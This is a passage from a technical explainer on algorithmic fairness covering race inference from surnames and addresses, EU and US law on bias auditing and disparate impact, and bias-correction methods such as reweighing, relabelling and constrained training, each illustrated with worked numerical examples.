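The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst divides each product by the sum of the products to get probabilities. In a hypothetical example, 50% of people with the applicant's surname are Black, 40% are white and 10% are from other groups. The applicant's area is home to 60 of every million Black Americans, 10 of every million white Americans and 20 of every million other Americans.

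| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Residents of the area per million of the group | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Product | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability (product / 36) | 83% | 11% | 6% |

If the same person lived in an area with 5, 40 and 20 per million, the probability of being Black would fall to 12%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a racial group. It relies heavily on address to distinguish Black from white Americans, because they share many surnames. The method is therefore likely to misclassify Black people in mostly white areas and white people in mostly Black areas.

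These errors can distort a measured disparity in either direction. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 white applicants and 500 of 1,000 Black applicants. An analyst assigns each applicant to the more likely group and misclassifies 300 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white ones.

| | Approval rate, "Black" | Approval rate, "white" | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0.71 |
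| Inferred race, errors unrelated to approval | 52.5% | 65% | 12.5 points | 0.81 |
| Inferred race, errors related to approval | 41% | 72.5% | 31 points | 0.57 |

In the second row, the errors mix the two groups and shrink the measured gap, so a lender with a ratio below 0.8 appears to have one above it. But where people live also affects their chances of getting a loan. For instance, Black applicants in mostly white areas may have higher incomes than other Black applicants. In the third row, the lender approves 210 of the 300 misclassified Black applicants and 40 of the 100 misclassified white applicants, with the same overall totals as before. The measured gap is then 1.5 times the real one.

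An analyst can try to undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by the difference in the share of people who really are Black between the two assigned groups. In both cases, that share is 87.5% in the group assigned Black and 25% in the group assigned white, a difference of 62.5 percentage points. Dividing the 12.5-point gap by 0.625 gives 20 points, the right answer. In the third row, the same division gives 50 points, which is far worse than no adjustment. To find out which case applies, an organisation that infers race still has to ask at least a sample of people for their true race.

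### The EU's exception for bias detection

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception to the restrictions on special categories. Article 10(5) let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the rule to a new Article 4a. It has six conditions:

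- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
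- The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Two of these conditions can make auditing difficult. The ban on access by others, read literally, excludes independent auditors. A provider that deletes the data after correcting a bias cannot check a year later whether the correction still works unless it collects the data again.

Article 4a also covers more organisations than the old rule. Deployers, which use AI systems, and providers of other AI systems and models may now process special categories of personal data under the same conditions, if the bias is likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, deployers can cause bias too, and risk-scoring tools outside the high-risk category can keep groups from public services. In January 2026, EU privacy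 authorities recommended keeping the requirement that such processing be "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review. The final agreement reinstated that requirement, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports.

For these newly covered organisations, the rule is only a permission. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but the Omnibus postponed this duty. It now applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), hiring and credit systems already on the market by the December date come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unmodified hiring model released in November 2027 without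 the Act ever requiring its provider to test it for bias. The permission already applies, so providers can start early, but they will have to choose their own methods because, as Ceccon and colleagues point out, regulators have not defined how to detect and correct bias in practice.

Guessing ethnicity from surnames would probably not avoid the EU's rules on special-category data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this category can include data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly.

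### Race in US audits, training and decisions

In the US, it is generally lawful for an employer to measure selection rates by race after making its decisions, subject to the limits on asking people their race. Measuring the rates doesn't change how anyone is treated. The legal risk begins when the employer acts on the results.

US law most clearly prohibits using protected attributes in the final decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from treating individuals differently because of race, which includes adding points for applicants of one race or giving them a lower cut-off. A 1991 amendment specifically bans such adjustments to employment tests. Group-specific thresholds are therefore very hard to use lawfully in US hiring. Lenders have had slightly more room. In 2020 the CFPB gave them a guide to designing credit programmes for underserved communities, but has since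 withdrawn it as outdated, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

The use of race in training is less settled. A developer can use data on race to adjust a model that doesn't take race as an input, so two people with the same inputs get the same score. Supporters can compare this to designing a fair exam. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better. But the court also said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

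*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel dated 9 June 2026, takes a stricter view. It argues that even a neutral-looking action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, training a model to select more people from one racial group would be suspect, even if the finished model received no data on race.

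### The retreat from disparate impact

An employer can also break the law by failing to correct a biased model. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, courts have held employers liable for practices that disproportionately exclude one group without good reason, even if no one meant to discriminate. Under Title VII, such a disparate-impact case has three steps.

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
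2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

In April 2024, federal agencies warned that automated systems could produce unlawful discrimination and named historical bias in datasets as one cause (Justice Department, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights*, 2024). Under the Trump administration, many of the same agencies have since stopped disparate-impact enforcement. The Education Department dropped its rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The health department has also removed the standard (KFF, *HHS's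 Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel would keep the three steps but make them much harder for plaintiffs. At step 1, they would need strong proof that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. At step 2, the employer would only have to show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. A hiring model with any plausible connection to the job would probably pass.

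The opinion does not change the statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stops testing its models because federal agencies have lost interest could still lose a private lawsuit.

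The attorneys general of California, New York, Illinois and 11 other states made a similar point in September 2026 in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and said they would continue to enforce protections against disparate impact. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). The attorneys general also recommended that organisations collect data to make sure their practices are fair. Three months later, the EEOC voted to collect less data.

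### For and against group-conscious correction

Both sides accept that lopsided results can be evidence of hidden intent, but they disagree about what should happen when there is no intent.

The attorneys general argue that neutral-looking rules can unfairly exclude people even if nobody intends it, and that removing such barriers benefits everyone. This argument seems especially strong for machine learning. If the law punished only intentional discrimination, an employer that bought a biased model in good faith would have little legal reason to check it.

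The Office of Legal Counsel replies that nearly every job qualification affects some group disproportionately, so employers who fear lawsuits will balance their workforces by race, at the expense of individuals in whichever group is over the target. The Federal Trade Commission gave a similar reason for its own retreat from disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Office also argues that disparate-impact law protects majority groups equally, so a correction that lowered white applicants' selection rate could itself lead to a claim.

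This objection is weaker if the labels are biased, because the employer can defend correcting them as an improvement in accuracy. If the labels are unbiased, the extra places for one group are taken from people whom the model correctly rated higher, who then have a real complaint.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

The third step of a disparate-impact case matters more for models than it did for written exams. An employer with an exam may have only one or two practical substitutes, but a developer can train thousands of models on the same data, and many of them may be about equally accurate while selecting different people. Emily Black, Pauline Kim, Solon Barocas and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies using models in areas like hiring, housing and credit should be legally required to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory ones. Unlike most rejected applicants, these companies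 are in a good position to search because they have the data and can retrain the model.

In a simple search, the developer trains many versions with different features and settings, discards those that predict too poorly, picks the remaining one with the smallest disparity and tests it on fresh data. Deciding what counts as equally effective is the hard part. Suppose the current model has an impact ratio of 0.70 and an alternative has 0.82. Their predictions differ on 200 of 2,000 test cases, and the current model is right in 102 of these and the alternative in 98. The current model is therefore 0.2 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

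The Office of Legal Counsel would require the person suing to prove that the alternative serves the employer's goals just as well, including on cost. In its view, refusing an alternative suggests discrimination only when the alternative has no downside, because an employer then has no innocent reason to refuse. Under this standard, either those four cases or the cost of replacing the current model might be enough to defend it.

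Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Barocas, a proponent of the idea, have argued that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model will work, because a model that looks better on existing data may not be better on new cases. They would rely partly on a standard of reasonableness. The risk that a model only looks better grows with the number of models searched, since the best of a thousand impact ratios is probably due partly to luck.

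Another objection is that choosing a model for its racial results is itself a decision based on race. An employer that finds the 0.82 model may therefore face a private or state lawsuit if it refuses to switch, or a challenge from federal agencies if it switches to change the racial balance.

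## Reweighting the data and replacing the labels

After an audit finds a disparity, the most direct response is to change the training data. A developer can give records different weights, add or remove records, or change the labels. These pre-processing methods leave the learning algorithm unchanged, so they work with almost any kind of model. Each relies on an assumption about what the data would have looked like without the bias, and a correction that helps when the assumption is true can do harm when it is false.

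### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method they call reweighing. It gives each record the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it.

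Suppose an employer's records show that it hired 72 of 120 men and 24 of 80 women, which is 60% of the men, 30% of the women and 48% of everyone. If hiring had been unrelated to sex, hired women would make up 40% × 48% = 19.2% of the records. They make up only 12%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 19.2 / 12 = 1.6.

| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
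| Men, hired | 72 | 28.8% | 36% | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| Men, rejected | 48 | 31.2% | 24% | 1.3 | 62.4 |
| Women, hired | 24 | 19.2% | 12% | 1.6 | 38.4 |
| Women, rejected | 56 | 20.8% | 28% | 0.74 | 41.6 |

The weighted hiring rate is 48% for both groups: 57.6 out of 120 for men and 38.4 out of 80 for women. During training, an error on a hired woman counts twice as much as an error on a hired man. The labels stay the same, and the finished model does not need anyone's sex as an input. The method is simple, and the open-source toolkit AIF360 includes an implementation. Amsterdam reweighted the data for a welfare model.

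Reweighing balances the training data but does not guarantee balanced predictions. One reason is that it gives every hired woman the same weight. Suppose the employer hired men with and without degrees but hired women only if they had degrees. The data then contain no hired women without degrees to give more weight, so the hiring rate for women without degrees stays at zero after reweighing. A model that can infer sex from other features may still reject them all.

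The method also treats 48% as the right rate for both groups, which assumes that men and women have the same true base rate and that the employer hired the right number of people in total. If the employer's only fault was to reject qualified women, the right rate might be 60% for everyone. Kamiran and Calders keep the total fixed because a positive decision often uses up a limited resource, such as a bank's loans or a university's places.

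They give one example where equal base rates are plausible. Several researchers survey patients in different hospitals, and one of them is quicker than the others to record anxiety. If that researcher covers Eindhoven, the data will make Eindhoven's patients look unusually anxious, and it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the researcher. In another of their examples, the groups really differ. A bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, but ethnicity predicts it. Using ethnicity would make the bank's predictions more accurate, but it would be illegal discrimination. Correcting the data in this case enforces a legal rule without making the data more accurate.

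Reweighing can also create a bias when the gap has a legitimate explanation. Suppose the employer was filling two jobs and accepted men and women at the same rate in each, but most of the women applied for the more competitive one.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Men's rate after reweighing | Women's rate after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job with many openings | 63 of 84 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 65% | 87% |
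| Job with few openings | 9 of 36 (25%) | 18 of 72 (25%) | 17% | 42% |

The totals are the same as before, so the weights are too. But a model trained on the weighted data would learn that women are better candidates than men for both jobs. Calculating the weights separately for each job avoids this, and here every weight would be 1. Kamiran and Calders accept that some differences are legitimate. If men have had more car crashes, for example, an insurer that bases its decisions on past crashes may turn down more men. Someone still has to judge whether the explanation is itself the result of discrimination, since the employer may have steered women towards the job with few openings.

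### Relabelling, adding and removing records

For learning methods that cannot use weights, the developer can drop and duplicate records until the counts roughly match the weighted ones. In the hiring example, this means dropping 14 hired men and 14 rejected women, and duplicating 14 rejected men and 14 hired women. Uniform sampling picks these records at random. Preferential sampling first trains a model to rank everyone by their chance of being hired, then picks the records closest to the borderline, where Kamiran and Calders think discrimination is most likely to have changed the decision. It drops the highest-ranked rejected women and duplicates the lowest-ranked hired women.

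A more drastic method, which they call massaging, changes the labels themselves. It uses the same kind of ranking. The number of labels to change in each group is

M = gap in positive rates × women × men / total,

or 0.3 × 80 × 120 / 200 = 14.4, rounded up to 15. The developer relabels the 15 highest-scoring rejected women as hired and the 15 lowest-scoring hired men as rejected. The rates become 39 out of 80 for women and 57 out of 120 for men, or 49% and 48%.

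Massaging is at least meant to find the women whom the employer wrongly rejected. But the model that ranks them is trained on the biased labels, so it may give those women low scores too. And if the employer judged the men correctly, the method adds 15 false labels to the data. Jiang and Nachum (2019) add in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that changing labels or features may legally count as training on falsified data.

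Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on Adult, the income dataset. A model that classified people by their seven nearest neighbours in the data predicted high incomes for men 17.9 percentage points more often than for women. Preferential sampling cut this gap to 0.1 points. With a decision tree, it cut the gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Across their experiments, massaging and preferential sampling usually combined accuracy and equality better than reweighing and uniform sampling did.

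Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy on unaltered test records, which penalizes a corrected model if those records are biased. They concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable in that case, but any other measure would require them to assume which labels were wrong.

How much correcting the data changes a model's predictions also depends on the model. When Kamiran and Calders used massaging with nearest-neighbour models, increasing the number of neighbours from 1 to 19 raised the accuracy and the remaining gap. A model that averages over many neighbours is less sensitive to a few changed labels. A developer whose priority is removing the gap should therefore choose a model that responds strongly to small changes in the data, although this sensitivity is a weakness in most other settings.

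A newer method calculates how many records to add to or remove from each group. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), by Bruno Scarone, who helped develop the method, explains that it starts by measuring uniform bias, the percentage by which a group's success rate falls short of the whole population's. In the hiring example, women's 30% success rate is 37.5% below the overall 48%. The algorithm then finds additions or removals that bring every group to the overall rate without changing that rate. It can handle several protected attributes at once and outcomes with more than two values. Experts can also set a target other than equality if they believe part of a gap is genuine.

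Adding 28 hired women and 30 rejected men to the hiring data would give hiring rates of 52 out of 108 for women and 72 out of 150 for men, both about 48%. Making the rates exactly equal takes more records because only whole records can be added. The smallest exact solution that only adds records needs 36 hired women, 9 rejected women and 30 rejected men. For COMPAS, the larger reoffending dataset, AIhub reports that the exact solution needed more than 182,000 new records, while an approximate one with about 11,600 left almost no bias. Six kinds of model trained on three corrected datasets showed no significant loss of performance.

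Uniform bias depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If 20% of women and 80% of men succeed, women are 60% below the overall rate when there are equal numbers of each. When women make up 90% of the population, they are 23% below it, because the overall rate is then mostly their own. The impact ratio is 0.25 in both cases. Scarone regards the ratio's failure to distinguish such datasets as a blind spot, although a woman has a quarter of a man's chance of success in both.

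Finding the new records is the greater difficulty. An employer that hired few women cannot find more records of hired women in its own files. Another company's records may describe women hired for different jobs, and artificial records reproduce their creator's beliefs about qualified women.

### Working backwards from a biased labeller

Reweighing calculates its weights once, from four counts. Jiang and Nachum instead derive weights from an explicit theory of how the labels became biased, and keep adjusting them until the model's predictions meet a chosen fairness criterion.

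They suppose that everyone has a true probability of deserving a positive label, and that these true probabilities satisfy the criterion. A labeller then tries to be accurate but has some bias. Formally, the recorded probabilities are as close to the true ones as they can be while containing a given amount of bias. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. From this it follows that

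P_true(y given x) ∝ P_recorded(y given x) × exp(λ₁c₁(x, y) + … + λ_K c_K(x, y)).

Here x is a person's features and y is the label. Each function c expresses one fairness requirement, and each λ describes how strongly the labeller violated it.

For demographic parity, the formula means that the labeller multiplied the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every member of a group. For example, a lender's staff might have halved the odds for every woman but judged men correctly.

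| Woman's true chance of deserving a loan | True odds | Recorded odds | Recorded chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 11% |

Giving women's positive labels twice the weight of their negative ones reverses this. Among 90 women like those in the first row, the staff approved 60 and refused 30. With the weights, the approvals count as 120 and the refusals as 30, which gives the true approval rate of 80%. The same weights work in the other rows.

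Nobody knows the factor in advance, so the procedure searches for it.

1. Give every record the same weight and train a model.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions are from meeting the fairness criterion.
3. If a group gets too few positive predictions, raise the weight of its positive labels relative to its negative ones. If it gets too many, do the reverse.
4. Train the model again with the new weights, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

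Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels if their theory of the labeller is right and the λ values are correct. The weights also change the mix of people in the data, which qualifies this guarantee. In the example, women in the first row end up with more total weight than the same number of women in the third. A flexible model can still learn the right probability for each kind of person, but a simple model that can't fit every kind exactly may learn different probabilities from those it would have learned from the true labels.

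The assumptions are a bigger limitation. Like reweighing, the demographic-parity version requires equal true base rates. If those rates differ, the search will still find weights that equalise the predictions, but those weights will not recover the truth. For equal opportunity, the fairness requirement is defined by the true labels, which the developer does not have.

The labeller's bias must also have worked as the theory describes, by multiplying the odds of a positive label by a single factor. In the lending example from Adriaensen and colleagues, loan officers turn down 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay. An 80% chance of a positive label then becomes 72%, and a 20% chance becomes 18%. The odds fall by 36% and 12% respectively, so no single factor can undo both. Multiplying the odds also has no effect on anyone whose true chance is 100%. The theory therefore implies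 that biased staff never refuse a woman who is certain to deserve the loan, which does not fit a history of turning away outstanding candidates because of their sex.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

The methods so far try to repair the labels in the records. Sometimes a developer can use different labels instead, as the best-known study of label bias shows. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes that gave people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year.

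The researchers had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later outcomes. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

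At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs confirmed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration against this label would have found almost nothing wrong.

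The bias came from the difference between needing care and receiving it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients' care. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments even with insurance, and that distrust and doctors' own biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

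To measure the effect on selection, the team ran a simulation that replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not match this result, because the simulation used conditions recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

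In a second experiment, the team trained new models on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergencies and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost was a disadvantage only if the goal was to find expensive patients. The top 3% of patients chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model.

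Doctors' judgement did little to make up for the bad label. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

Reweighing would have made matters worse here. Black patients were about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected, so the algorithm already chose them at a higher rate than white patients. Equalising the rates would have reduced their share to 12%. They were entitled to a larger share because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. Reweighing rules this out because it assumes equal base rates.

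There were reasons to use cost as the label. The programmes aimed partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the new label could still understate Black patients' needs.

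### Matching the correction to the fault

False or badly chosen labels need different repairs from people missing from the data, so it helps to know which problem does more damage. Besides the Adult results for men and women, the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues covered seven other combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The table shows the gap between groups in true positive rates, in percentage points, after different kinds of damage to the disadvantaged group's training data. Proxy strength measures how well a model can predict a person's group from other features, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

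| Dataset and attribute | No damage | Group left out | A fifth of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Community crime, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Skin images, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
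| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| US employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

In the first five rows, relabelling all of the group's positive examples left a far wider gap than removing the group did.

In the last two rows, the gap stayed small partly because the model became worse for both groups, so these results may not be reassuring. When proxies are weak, the model cannot easily distinguish the group with false labels, so it applies what it learns from those labels to everybody. In the employment data, the false labels also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate, and Ceccon and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the COMPAS and credit data.

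They recommend that developers find and compare several possible labels, much as Obermeyer's team did. They also suggest saving scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing, where it can reveal a problem, because adding it to the training data often changes little.

To help developers identify the fault, the researchers propose a test that needs no clean data. The developer trains a model on the suspect labels and checks how reliably it ranks people with positive labels above people with negative ones. If the ranking is less reliable for the disadvantaged group, false labels are a possible reason. When the researchers added false labels, the measure rose for nearly every dataset, though barely for COMPAS. They have not set a threshold above which the measure is too high, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups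 that really differ.

Adriaensen and colleagues show why the distinction matters. If a model approves fewer women than men, the disparity could have three causes, each with a different remedy.

| Cause | What is wrong with the data | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Staff wrongly refused some women | Allow for the staff's error rate during training |
| Measurement bias | A feature, such as days worked, understates women's job stability | Correct the feature |
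| Historical bias | Nothing is misrecorded, but past discrimination lowered women's incomes | Train on the data as they are, then adjust the incomes used for new predictions |

Reweighing would do nothing about pure measurement bias. If men and women receive positive labels at the same rate, every weight is 1, yet a model that does not use sex as an input will still score women too low because of the faulty feature. When the bias is historical, changing the labels would falsify accurate records, though a lender might still adjust its predictions to offset past discrimination.

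Their method lets a developer write the suspected cause of the bias as a short program in ProbLog, a language for rules with probabilities. For label bias, the model predicts who can repay, and the program converts this into a prediction of what the staff would have recorded. Training compares only the second prediction with the data. In the lending example, the model can therefore learn a true chance of 80% from records that show 72%. The method thus handles the loan officers who did not fit Jiang and Nachum's theory.

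On artificial data with known biases, models trained this way came close to models trained on unbiased data. Massaging also equalised the groups' approval rates, but it was less accurate. When the researchers made the groups truly different and then added label bias, their method removed only the bias, while massaging removed the whole gap, including the real part.

However, the developer has to supply the error rate, because it cannot be estimated from the biased records alone. The developer can estimate it from a small sample that has both biased and correct labels. The estimate need not be exact. When the true rate was 30%, small errors in the assumed rate made little difference.

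Adriaensen and colleagues also tried the method on human prejudice, using data from an earlier experiment. The experimenters had primed annotators to be biased against boys, then asked them to read descriptions of students and guess who would pass an exam. The researchers knew the students' actual results, so they could check predictions against them. Their method predicted the actual results better than massaging and the other corrections did. But when they scored the same models against the annotators' guesses, the other corrections appeared to be better, so a developer with only those biased labels would have picked the wrong method.

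## Training a classifier under fairness constraints

A developer who reweighs or relabels the training data has no guarantee that the finished model will treat groups more equally. The alternative is to make fairness part of the training problem and look for the most accurate model among those that keep the differences between groups within a set limit. For demographic parity, the problem is to

minimise error(h) subject to |P(h = 1 given group a) − P(h = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a,

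where h is the model and ε is the limit. If ε is 0.05, each group's rate of positive predictions must be within 5 percentage points of the overall rate. Two groups can then differ by as much as 10 points, because one may be above the overall rate and the other below it, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on bias-correction methods, points out. For equalised odds, the limit applies separately to people with positive labels and people with negative ones.

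Most learning algorithms can minimise error but have no setting for a fairness constraint. Some researchers rewrote particular algorithms to add one. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) instead enforced the constraint by repeatedly training an unmodified algorithm on reweighted data. They call this a reduction because it turns an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones. Kearns and colleagues later extended an early version of the method to large numbers of subgroups.

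### The reductions method

The method replaces each limit with a price. Every group has two limits, one against a rate that is too high and one against a rate that is too low. The prices and the model's error together form the Lagrangian,

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σ λ_k × (v_k(h) − ε).

Here v_k(h) is the model's deviation in the direction that limit k restricts, and the multiplier λ_k sets how heavily L penalises exceeding that limit. If the multipliers are too small, the model that minimises L will exceed the limits, and if they are too large, it will lose more accuracy than necessary.

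Agarwal and colleagues find the right multipliers by setting up a game between two players. One chooses a model to make L small, and the other chooses multipliers to make it large. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their choice, and the first player has the most accurate model that respects the limits. The procedure approaches the equilibrium in rounds.

1. Give every limit a running score, θ_k, of 0.
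2. Calculate the multipliers, λ_k = B × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)), where B is a cap on their total.
3. Convert the multipliers into an extra cost, which may be negative, for each positive prediction in a group.
4. Train an ordinary learner with these costs as weights on the records.
5. Add η × (v_k(h) − ε) to each θ_k, where η is a learning rate, and return to step 2.

The score for each limit rises if the latest model exceeded that limit and falls otherwise. Step 2 uses the exponential of each score, so a limit that the models repeatedly exceed soon has a much larger multiplier than the rest. This exponentiated-gradient update gives the algorithm its name.

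For demographic parity, the extra cost of a positive prediction for a member of group a is

δ_a = λ_a / p_a − Σ λ,

where p_a is the group's share of the data, λ_a is its "too high" multiplier minus its "too low" multiplier, and the sum covers all groups.

### One round by hand

The employer from the previous section hired 72 of 120 men and 24 of 80 women. In this example, the new model's only input is the applicant's career history, and the developer wants exactly equal rates, so ε is 0.

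| Career history | Men hired | Women hired | Hired / rejected, round 1 | Hired / rejected, weighted for round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 63 of 72 | 12 of 24 | 75 / 21 | 54 / 17 |
| With a break | 9 of 12 | 12 of 40 | 21 / 31 | 25 / 13 |
| Short | 0 of 36 | 0 of 16 | 0 / 52 | 0 / 58 |

In round 1 every score is 0, so the two opposite limits on each group cancel out and the learner trains as usual. It follows the majority in each row and recommends only people with unbroken careers, who make up 60% of the men, 30% of the women and 48% of everyone. The model's recommendations differ from 42 of the 200 records, an error rate of 21%.

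The men's rate is 12 points above the overall rate, and the women's is 18 points below it. With η = 5, the score for "men too high" becomes 5 × 0.12 = 0.6, and the score for "women too low" becomes 5 × 0.18 = 0.9. The opposite limits get −0.6 and −0.9. With B = 1, step 2 then gives net multipliers of 0.20 for men and −0.33 for women, so the extra costs are

- men: 0.20 / 0.6 − (0.20 − 0.33) = 0.47
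- women: −0.33 / 0.4 − (0.20 − 0.33) = −0.70.

The results use unrounded multipliers. Every error originally carried a penalty of 1. Now the penalty for recommending a man whom the employer rejected is 1.47, and the penalty for passing over a man whom it hired is 0.53 higher than for recommending him. The corresponding weights for women are 0.30 and 1.70. If the women's adjustment went below −1, recommending a rejected woman would carry a lower penalty than rejecting her, and the procedure would in effect relabel her as hired.

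The learner now trains on the weighted records. Among people with a career break, most of whom are women, the hired records outweigh the rejected ones by 25 to 13. The round 2 model therefore recommends people with a career break as well, so it recommends 70% of the men and 80% of the women overall. The women's rate is now higher than the men's, so the multipliers fall. Later rounds settle into a repeating cycle of one model like the first followed by three like the second.

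When averaged in those proportions, the models recommend everyone with an unbroken career, 75% of people with a career break and nobody with a short career. The recommendation rate is 67.5% for both men and women, and the error is 24.75%. The only fixed rules based on career history that could equalise the rates are recommending everyone and recommending no one.

### What the guarantee covers

Agarwal and colleagues proved how close the averaged model comes to the best one of its type. Let ν measure how far from equilibrium the procedure may be when it stops. On new people from the same population, the model's error is at most 2ν above the lowest possible under the limits, and it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. Sampling error adds to both bounds. For most kinds of model, it shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so it is about ten times larger for a group with 100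 records than for one with 10,000.

These are worst-case results, and a tighter limit on the excess can require many more rounds. With B = 1, as in the hand-worked example, the limit is more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing, even though the procedure works. With B = 20 and ν = 0.05, the excess is at most 5.5 points, but for two groups the procedure is only guaranteed to stop within about 4 million rounds. It can stop much sooner, because it checks after each round whether it is close enough. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best model for the weights in every round, but many learners only approximate it.

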